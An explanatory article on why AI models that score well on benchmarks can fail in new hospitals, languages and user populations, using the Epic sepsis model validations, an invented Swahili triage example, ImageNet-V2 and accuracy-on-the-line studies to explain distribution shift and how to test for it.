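# Why a model that passes benchmarks can fail in new domains, languages and user populations, and how to test for it

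## What a benchmark score says and what it leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, and developers, researchers and buyers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A score describes how a model did on those cases. Most people who look one up want to know how the model will do in a particular setting of use, meaning a specific place, language, group of users and task. Performance there can differ a good deal from performance on the benchmark. The patients may be sicker than those in the test, the messages may arrive in another language, or the test may have rewarded an ability that the users do not need. One of the better documented cases comes from American hospitals.

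### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model to predict it. The model computed a score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour, and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital chose. Epic had built the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations, and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

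In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, researchers at Michigan Medicine published an external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a site that wasn't involved in building it. They measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The following counts from their study use an alert threshold of six, which is within Epic's recommended range.

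| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

This table gives four standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a system flags, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it does not flag, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, here 80%. An alarm that never went off would have had an accuracy of 93%, because 93% of the stays involved no sepsis.

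In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, attributed Epic's much higher figure to how the company defined a sepsis case. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing habits vary between hospitals, and clinicians miss cases. The two sides had measured different things, and Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. The same model had an AUC of 0.83 at another hospital that also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, which fits this explanation.

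Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying that the Michigan team had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before turning the model on. The objection is partly valid for the alert counts, because a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have missed more than the two thirds of sepsis patients already missed, and the objection doesn't apply to the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

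These findings concern the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and can be tuned to a hospital's own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and measured AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, about what Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86) or better. The old result therefore no longer applies to Epic's current product, but it still matters for hospitals using the original. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still ran the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals ran the new one.

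### What a held-out test can support

Epic's internal figure served the same purpose as a benchmark score does for most AI models. Developers usually get such a score by the holdout method, in which they set some cases aside, train the model on the rest, and then test it on the cases they set aside. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out what this procedure can justify.

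The test cases are a sample, and the sample comes from a population of cases, which is everything that the same method of collection could have turned up. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its right answer and ℓ for the penalty when the model's answer differs from y. The score on n test cases is the average penalty,

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the quantity of interest is the expected penalty on a fresh case from the population,

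R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

A benchmark score is a sound estimate of a model's accuracy across the distribution the test cases come from if the cases had no influence on the model, were drawn independently from that same distribution, and are numerous enough. If a model gets 90% of 100 cases right, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way. With 2,500 cases, it is about one point. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that these conditions can be relaxed. For instance, if developers repeatedly consult the same test set while improving a model, the score may still be a usable estimate, but with a wider margin of error.

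Generalizing from a benchmark's questions even to similar ones can change what one may conclude. In *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Its researchers analysed 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. On a test of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because another draw of similar questions might have closed the gap.

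The holdout argument covers only similar cases, meaning those from the same source as the training or benchmark cases. These are called in-distribution, and cases from a different source are called out-of-distribution. A hospital in Michigan could not use the argument to infer its own results from records collected at three other organisations. Collecting more of those records would not have helped, because even another million would have made Epic's figure more precise only for those three organisations.

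A random split also hides some faults because it can leave the same artefact in both halves of a dataset, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. If doctors at the source hospitals order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, that clue appears in both the training and held-out cases and improves the model's score on both.

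### Level, ranking and relevance

Someone who uses a benchmark score to predict how a model will perform in a particular setting may be making any of three assumptions: that the model will perform as well there, that models will rank in the same order, or that the benchmark measures the ability the setting requires. One assumption can hold when another fails, and the sepsis studies include an example of each.

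A model with a good published AUC may still need a different alert threshold at each hospital. Wong and colleagues found that for the second version of the Epic sepsis model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital like Michigan's that used Emory's threshold would have caught fewer cases than it planned for. At 60% sensitivity, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% in Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. The two sites made up solely of specialist referral centres, where patients are sicker and stay longer, had the lowest AUCs. An earlier study of the first version found a similar pattern across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer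 and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

The ranking of the two models was more stable than their scores. On the same encounters, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, but the new model beat it at every site and every threshold. A buyer who only had to choose between the two could have relied on a comparison from any one of these hospitals. This is weak evidence that rankings are stable in general, because it covers two models from one developer, and the hospitals had tuned the newer one to their own patients. A buyer who compared scores from different hospitals could also have got the order backwards, since the old model's best score (0.84) was higher than the new model's worst (0.82). Even a stable ranking doesn't show whether the best model available is good enough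 for a clinic.

Relevance is the hardest of the three to judge from scores. Mukundan and colleagues call it construct validity, meaning whether the system assesses the property it claims to assess. They distinguish it from external validity, which is whether the evidence extends to the people and circumstances of the intended use. A sepsis alarm is meant to warn staff of sepsis they have not yet noticed. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to check whether the first Epic model did this. They scored the model three times on the same patients, changing only which predictions counted.

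| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those also before any sign that clinicians were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model scored 0.47, no better than chance, on the predictions that could have given a doctor new information. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient formally met the criteria, and much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from data reflecting those actions. Part of the drop from 0.87 to 0.47 occurred because any model has fewer orders and test results to work with early in a stay. Both scores come from the same model in the same hospital, and a change of population did not cause the drop.

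The second version does better on this point. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 under the clinical definition of sepsis that Epic had used to train the model, and it did not fall when they excluded predictions made after doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that often comes first when staff suspect sepsis. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, though none of the three results is wrong. It was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance.

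The score also depends on the unit being counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated an untuned copy of the second version on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine near Boston. When they counted each stay once, by its highest relevant score, they got an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The lack of tuning probably accounts for some of the drop, since Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with a similar eight-hour window. The hourly count is still closer to what a ward nurse experiences, because alerts arrive one at a time, before anyone knows how the stay will end.

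### A triage assistant for Swahili-speaking clinics

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A triage assistant reads patients' written messages and flags the urgent ones for a nurse. Its developer tested it on English messages, 20% of which were urgent, and found that its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. In 1,000 such messages, 200 are urgent, and the assistant flags 180 of them and misses 20. Of the other 800, it leaves 720 unflagged and flags 80 by mistake. Its accuracy is 90%, and its positive predictive value is 69%, because 180 of the 260 flagged messages are urgent.

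The developer now offers the assistant to a group of Swahili-speaking clinics, where 5% of messages are urgent. The language, the patients and the share of urgent messages have all changed, and statisticians call such differences distribution shift. The English test doesn't directly measure whether the assistant catches 90% of urgent messages in Swahili. A rival product that did worse in English may still do better in Swahili. If the English labels recorded which messages a doctor judged urgent on reading them, the clinics also have to decide whether they want the assistant to reproduce that judgement or to identify patients who will get worse. The 69% is less likely to hold in the clinics than the other figures because it depends on the share of urgent messages, so it would change even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

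The clinics need a qualification test, which decides whether they may use the model by testing it on cases from the setting of use. The pass mark is set before anyone sees the results. Unlike an external validation alone, this test ties the measurement to a decision. Wong and colleagues urge hospitals to validate the sepsis model locally, and Mukundan and colleagues note that voluntary NIST guidance calls for a response when a system is used outside the conditions in which it was validated. Mass General Brigham came close to the full procedure. For almost six months in 2024, its copy of the model scored every adult patient, with the results hidden from clinicians, before the hospital group considered using it. The clinics could do the same with Swahili messages, provided they set the pass mark first.

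## Describing how the setting of use differs from the benchmark

The clinics have to work out what has changed before they can judge how much of the English result will hold for Swahili messages. As before, x is a patient's message and y is the right answer for it, urgent or not urgent. P(x) is the mix of messages that arrive, P(y) is the share of messages with each answer, and P(y|x) is the chance of each answer for a given message. P(x|y) is the mix of messages among the urgent cases or among the non-urgent ones. Researchers name a shift after whichever of these distributions changes.

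- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. More patients dictate short messages, for example, but the right answer to any given message is the same as before.
- Prevalence shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Fewer messages are urgent, but the urgent ones read as they did before.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes, so the same message has a different right answer.

These definitions overlap. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that P(y|x) can change when prevalence changes. For example, an ambiguous message is less likely to be urgent in a place where few messages are urgent. Prevalence shift is still the easier problem, because a single correction for the new share of urgent cases applies to every message.

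The way people record inputs can change too. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish a patient's anatomy from its image, and call a change of scanner, resolution or protocol "acquisition shift". In their example, a team trains a prostate cancer model on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of younger men, and hospitals then use it with ordinary scanners on patients of other ages. Because image quality and age change together, the model may wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer.

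For a triage assistant, the equivalents are microphones, dictation software and spelling habits. Differences in these often amount to covariate shift, but they can do more damage when information is lost. If dictation software drops the "no" from "no chest pain", the assistant receives the same text that a patient with chest pain would send, so "urgent" is no longer reliably the right answer for that text.

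### Fewer urgent messages

In the invented triage example, the share of urgent messages falls from 20% to 5%. If sensitivity and specificity both stayed at 90%, the assistant would produce these counts in 1,000 clinic messages.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| All messages | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is still 90%, but the positive predictive value falls from 69% to 32%, because only 45 of the 140 flagged messages are urgent. With π for the share of urgent messages, the general formula is

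positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

Accuracy holds steady here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. An assistant with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would go from 92% accuracy to 94%, while its positive predictive value fell from 80% to 46%. In the original example, the shift also has benefits: nurses get 140 flags per 1,000 messages instead of 260, and the assistant misses 5 urgent patients instead of 20. But about two in three flags are now false, and nurses may start to ignore the flags.

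If the clinics know their own share of urgent messages, they can correct the assistant's probabilities with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes. In the English test, the odds that a flagged message was urgent were 180:80, or 2.25. The odds that any given message is urgent were 20:80 in the test but are 5:95 at the clinics, which is lower by a factor of 4.75. Dividing 2.25 by 4.75 gives odds of 0.47, or a probability of 32%, as in the table.

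This correction assumes that the urgent cases have the same mix of causes as before. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) cautions that the prevalence of a disease's causes is what really varies between places. If the assistant catches nearly all heart attacks but only half of severe malaria cases, its sensitivity will fall wherever malaria accounts for more of the urgent messages.

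### The same fever where malaria is common

A patient writes to an assistant that they have had a fever since yesterday and no other symptoms. In the place where the developer tested the assistant, the right advice might be to rest and write again if the fever lasts. But a patient who lives where malaria is common needs a malaria test promptly. This is concept shift, because the right answer to the same message differs between the two places.

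Suppose 10% of messages in both the English test and the clinics report only a fever, and the assistant correctly left all of them unflagged in the test. If the clinics want every one flagged, the assistant is wrong about all of them, and its accuracy drops by ten percentage points. The mix of messages hasn't changed, so any adjustment based on the mix would leave the English score unchanged.

Castro and colleagues discuss a related case, where health centres use different grading scales or annotators with different experience. They see no clear solution unless researchers can make explicit assumptions about how the labels changed, and say that people may have to relabel some of the data. In the clinics' case, local clinicians would label a sample of messages without seeing the English labels. The developer could also tell the assistant where each patient lives, which would remove the ambiguity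 in the fever message. But the English test would still contain no patients from malarial areas, so it could not measure how well the assistant uses that information.

### What unlabelled messages can show

Labelling messages takes clinicians' time, but unlabelled messages are plentiful. The clinics can use them to measure how many messages patients dictate, how long messages are and which spellings patients use. These measurements will reveal many changes in P(x), the distribution of inputs.

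A change in prevalence indirectly affects the share of messages that the assistant flags, which is 26% in the English test and 14% at the clinics. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the flagged share equals 0.1 + 0.8π, where π is the share of messages that are urgent, so 14% implies that 5% of messages are urgent. But the flagged share would also be 14% if 20% of messages were still urgent and sensitivity had fallen to 30% in Swahili. The clinics could not distinguish these two cases from the flagged share alone, even though the assistant would miss 5 urgent patients per 1,000 messages in the first case and 140 in the second.

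Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tried to distinguish changes in prevalence from changes in the images themselves without using labels. They compare the model's outputs on old and new images, as well as numerical summaries of the images. If either comparison shows a difference, they estimate the new prevalence, resample the old images to match it, and compare again. They attribute the shift to prevalence if the images no longer differ; otherwise, something about the images has changed as well.

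The team tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, creating shifts by resampling public datasets. Both comparisons were necessary. Comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women on chest X-rays, and only 25% of scanner changes in a test with 250 mammogram exams. Comparing images detected at least 80% of those scanner changes, whichever trained image encoder was used, but fewer than half of prevalence shifts on average. With 500 new images, the full procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts.

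These are good results for a method that needs no labels, though they come from images and simulated shifts. The procedure can't tell a change of scanner from a change of patients. It also assumes that P(y|x) stays fixed, so it would not reveal the malaria problem. (Roschewitz and colleagues make this assumption even for prevalence shift, which departs from the usual definition.)

Detecting a shift is also different from measuring the harm it does. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, found that performance dropped considerably on poor-quality images and on patients with other illnesses. They add that hospitals may not routinely record either attribute, so a shift in either one can go unnoticed unless someone compares the images directly.

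### Reweighting a score by case type

If the mix of cases differs from the benchmark's but the right answers are the same, the clinics can recalculate the benchmark score for their own mix. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of full written messages and 60% of short dictated ones (these figures are invented and separate from the 90% above). In the benchmark, 90% of messages are written and 10% dictated, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. At the clinics the split is 50/50, so the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, even though the assistant is no worse at either type of message.

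Statisticians call this importance weighting. Each benchmark case gets a weight equal to its type's share in the setting of use divided by its share in the benchmark. Here a dictated message gets a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1) and a written one about 0.56 (0.5/0.9). Weighting a few cases heavily makes the result less precise. In a benchmark of 1,000 messages, only 100 would be dictated, and the 95% margin of error would grow from about 1.6 points on the original score to about 5 points on the reweighted one.

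*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives three conditions for this to work. The right answer for a given input must be the same in the benchmark and the setting of use. Every type of case in the setting of use must also occur in the benchmark, since no weight can make up for a type with no cases. The types must also capture the differences that affect performance. If background noise hurts performance but the types don't account for it, and noisy recordings are more common at the clinics than among the benchmark's dictated messages, the 77.5% estimate will be too high.

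Chen and colleagues use a two-feature example to show why weighting on every detail of the input, rather than on a few chosen types, can fail. One feature has no effect on the model's performance, but its values in the new setting never occur in the old one. Every old case therefore gets a weight of zero, which makes the estimated performance zero too. Chen and colleagues instead ask users to write simple rules that sort cases by the differences the users expect, such as whether a sentence contains "not". In their experiments, this reduced the error in estimated performance by up to a factor of three compared with standard weighting.

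The clinics can't weight on language, because the English benchmark contains no Swahili messages. They could weight only on length and dictation, but that would assume that language makes no difference, and they most need to test whether that is true. Reweighting can show how a new mix of English messages would change the score, but to get a score for Swahili, the clinics have to test the model on Swahili messages.

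Someone also has to choose the types. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) recommends using expert knowledge to find features on which models systematically fail, and a nurse who reads these messages every day is a good person to ask. Some benchmarks already include usable categories. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, reports results by subject, and that other benchmarks label questions by grade or level. They also derive a way to estimate a reweighted score when experts have checked only some of the answers, using easily obtained signals such as another model's grades to reduce the uncertainty. Their experiments cover scores for each category, but only theory supports the reweighted version so far.

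Cases can also be sorted by difficulty. Suppose two models do equally well on easy questions and differ by 20 points on hard ones. The overall gap between them is 2 points on a benchmark with 10% hard questions, but 10 points in a workplace with 50%. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a limit on this distortion. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes, and W is the average distance the benchmark's questions would have to move to match the intended mix. The gap on the benchmark differs from the gap under the intended mix by at most L × W. If L is 0.5 and W is 0.1, the limit is 5 points, so a model that leads by more than 5 points under the intended mix also leads on the benchmark.

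Sun and colleagues found that W was at least 0.1 for 10 of 25 popular benchmarks when they took an even spread of difficulty as the intended mix. They chose an even spread as a neutral default for people who know nothing about their own mix. The result shows that many benchmarks favour some levels of difficulty. A particular clinic's mix could be closer to a benchmark's than an even spread is, or further from it.

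In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues that such mismatches tend to work against users. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with weaker planks where the pylons are further apart. If spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. When pylons stand at random, the experienced average is twice the ordinary average.

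The bridge argument applies if the benchmark counts every span once while users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users do would not have this bias. A revised version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), states the condition for each organisation's own work. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark when most of the organisation's tasks are those the system handles worst. In the triage example, the share of dictated messages rises by 40 percentage points and the system scores 35 points lower on them, which accounts for the whole 14-point drop (0.4 × 35).

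Gans concludes that providers should report performance by task category so that organisations can reweight it. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurement of how often benchmarks mislead buyers, but the recommendation does not depend on one. A clinic with only the 91.5% average could not have calculated the 77.5%, and the developer already has the category figures needed to do so.

### Why a distance between datasets is not enough

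It would be convenient to measure how far apart two settings are and read off the largest possible loss of accuracy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the classical result of this kind. In simplified notation,

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + d + c.

Here c measures how much the right answers differ between the settings, and is zero if they are the same. The distance d is twice the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of inputs. It runs from 0, when the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, to 2, when the settings have no inputs in common.

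In the dictation example, the old error is 8.5%. The share of dictated messages rises by 0.4, so d is 0.8 if messages of each type are otherwise alike in both places. The upper bound on the new error is then 88.5%, but the actual error is 22.5%. A sharper version without the factor of two gives 48.5%. This is still too high because the bound must also hold for a model that gets every written message right and every dictated one wrong, while the actual difference in error between the two types is 35 points. For English and Swahili messages with no text in common, d is 2, and the bound exceeds 200%.

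Ben-David and colleagues identify two problems with d. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions, and it counts differences between inputs that may be unrelated to the model's mistakes. They therefore derive a second bound, using a distance that counts only differences that affect how often two models of the same type disagree. Training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones gives an estimate of this distance from unlabelled data. But the second bound also includes the lowest combined error that a single model of that type can achieve across both settings, and measuring that requires labels from the new setting.

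*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) describes earlier bounds as "vacuous in practice" and says that methods that estimate the error instead are accurate on average but far too optimistic for a sizeable fraction of shifts. The paper's own bound uses unlabelled data and was informative across a wide range of benchmarks. It is only "almost" provable because it relies on a condition that held in practically all the tests, and a clinic without labels can't confirm that the condition holds for its own messages. Many researchers rely instead on patterns across models, such as accuracy on the line, the finding that models' accuracies on old and new data, after a transformation, often fall close to one straight line.

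### How much real prompts change

The examples so far assume how much a setting of use differs from the test data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures the differences in real requests to chatbots. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, which they shared in exchange for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept the conversations classified as English and built 192 pairs of datasets, in which the training prompts and the test prompts came from different periods, user groups or regions. The user groups are based on how early people started using the service and how heavily they used it, not on traits such as age or sex.

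The researchers compared two sets of prompts using a measure called MAUVE. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar prompts into clusters, and compares how often each set falls into each cluster. Scores range from near 0 for sets that differ greatly to near 1 for sets that are alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

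For each pair, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one model on the old users' prompts and another, which they call the oracle, on prompts from the same source as the test. The training answers for both came from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, then judged which model responded better to each of 100 test prompts. The rates below are for the model trained on the old users' prompts.

| What differed | Pairs | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
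|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a 73% average loss, meaning that the model lost 73% of its head-to-head comparisons. The figure is not a drop in accuracy, which the study did not measure. A model could lose most comparisons by giving answers that are adequate but slightly worse. The oracle is also hard to beat because it was trained on the new users' own kind of prompts, which a developer entering a new market usually doesn't have.

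The table also gives a reason to doubt that distance predicts loss. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate across user groups was twice as high. This may be partly because both models in the comparisons over time drew on some of the same earlier months. Within each type of difference, greater distance did often go with a higher loss rate. For example, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, which were unusually similar to Tokyo's, against 88% for regions overall. The study doesn't report a loss rate for random splits, so it is unclear how lopsided the judge's verdicts are when the prompts don't differ.

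Language probably explains some of the regional difference. One of the example prompts from Paris is in French, despite the English filter, and the researchers suggest that dialect and English as a second language also contribute.

The 81 models trained on the old users' prompts were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each learned from at most 10,000 prompts. Leading models train on far more varied requests, and LENS doesn't show how much their performance would drop. The study is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its existing customers' messages, as the triage developer might have done. For that company, a sample of messages from the new clinics could be useful for training as well as testing, as long as the company keeps the training and test messages separate.

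## Judging how far a benchmark score carries over

Once the clinics know how their messages differ from the English test, they need to estimate how much accuracy the assistant will lose. The theoretical bounds are too loose for this, so the estimate has to come from patterns across models. The best-known experiment on such patterns began as an attempt to keep the test conditions the same.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

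ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the website Flickr, as the original team had, and chose ones uploaded during a similar period. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The researchers then sampled 10,000 new pictures so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original test.

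Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. These are five of the models.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

With 10,000 pictures, the margin of error is about one point either way, so chance can't explain the drop. The order of the models barely changed. NASNet overtook PNASNet, but they started only 0.4 points apart and ended with the same score to one decimal place. A ranking like this is good evidence that a model scoring 83% is better than one scoring 74%, but poor evidence of which model is better when they are half a point apart.

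Each extra point a model scored on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. This suggests that years of tuning had not fitted models to the particular pictures in the old test, as many suspected. If it had, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, would have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, because they could not detect this from their data.

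A likelier explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. The researchers drew two further test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was only 3 points below the original on the set that required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2 points above the original on the set of pictures with the highest selection frequencies. So three sets of correctly labelled Flickr photographs gave average scores up to 14 points apart.

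In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found why matching the selection frequencies had not made the two tests equally hard. They compare the problem to flipping ordinary coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look two-headed, but about half of their next flips will be tails. Similarly, with about ten workers per picture, some ambiguous pictures got a high selection frequency by luck. When Engstrom's team showed each picture to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85% for the original pictures and 81% for the new ones. After the team corrected for the effect of luck, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

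Most of the drop therefore came from a difference in difficulty that a careful team had tried to remove and could not detect in its measurements. A clinic that followed the English triage test's procedure to build a test from Swahili messages would have less control over its difficulty than that team had.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how widely the stable ordering holds. They trained a varied set of models on one dataset and measured each model's accuracy on held-out cases from the same source and on cases from a different one. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, one point per model. In all, they used more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks.

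Before plotting, they applied the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where raw percentages bunch together, and the points then lie closer to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

The following table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed new accuracy that the line accounts for.

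| Old data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10, a set of small images | The same classes of object from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

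To see what such a line implies, take an invented one with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5.

| Old accuracy | Transformed | Minus 0.5 | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% |

The better models lose fewer points, but the best model's error rate grows by a larger factor (from 5% to 13%) than the middle model's (from 10% to 22%).

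Fitting the line requires labelled cases from the new setting and results for several models, so the clinics can't get the −0.5 from English data. If they had already tested several assistants on labelled Swahili messages, and the results lay close to a line, they could use that line to predict a new version's Swahili performance from its English score. Results in different languages may not follow such a line, however. A high R² can also mislead, because it partly reflects how widely the models' accuracies vary. In the ImageNet experiments, accuracies ran from 21% to 83%, and a line can fit that range very well while leaving the order of the top few models uncertain.

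Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the original source moved it along the line but not off it. A developer with plenty of English messages could therefore usually improve a model's scores elsewhere by improving its English score, but the gap between settings would remain.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of how a line could arise. Suppose every case has a difficulty, every model has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's transformed accuracy is

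Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers every model's transformed accuracy by the same amount. A test with more varied difficulties has a larger σ, which changes the slope. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It relies on the strong assumption that all models find the same cases hard. If some cases are hard only for models that have learned a particular cue, a single skill number can't describe the models, and the linear relationship may not hold.

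Miller and colleagues used a different model to derive a related condition, that the shift must not alter the pattern of variation among the input's features. They tested it by adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variation as the images. This supports the theory in one case, but a clinic has no comparable way to check whether a change of patients or language meets the condition.

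### Tissue slides and chest X-rays

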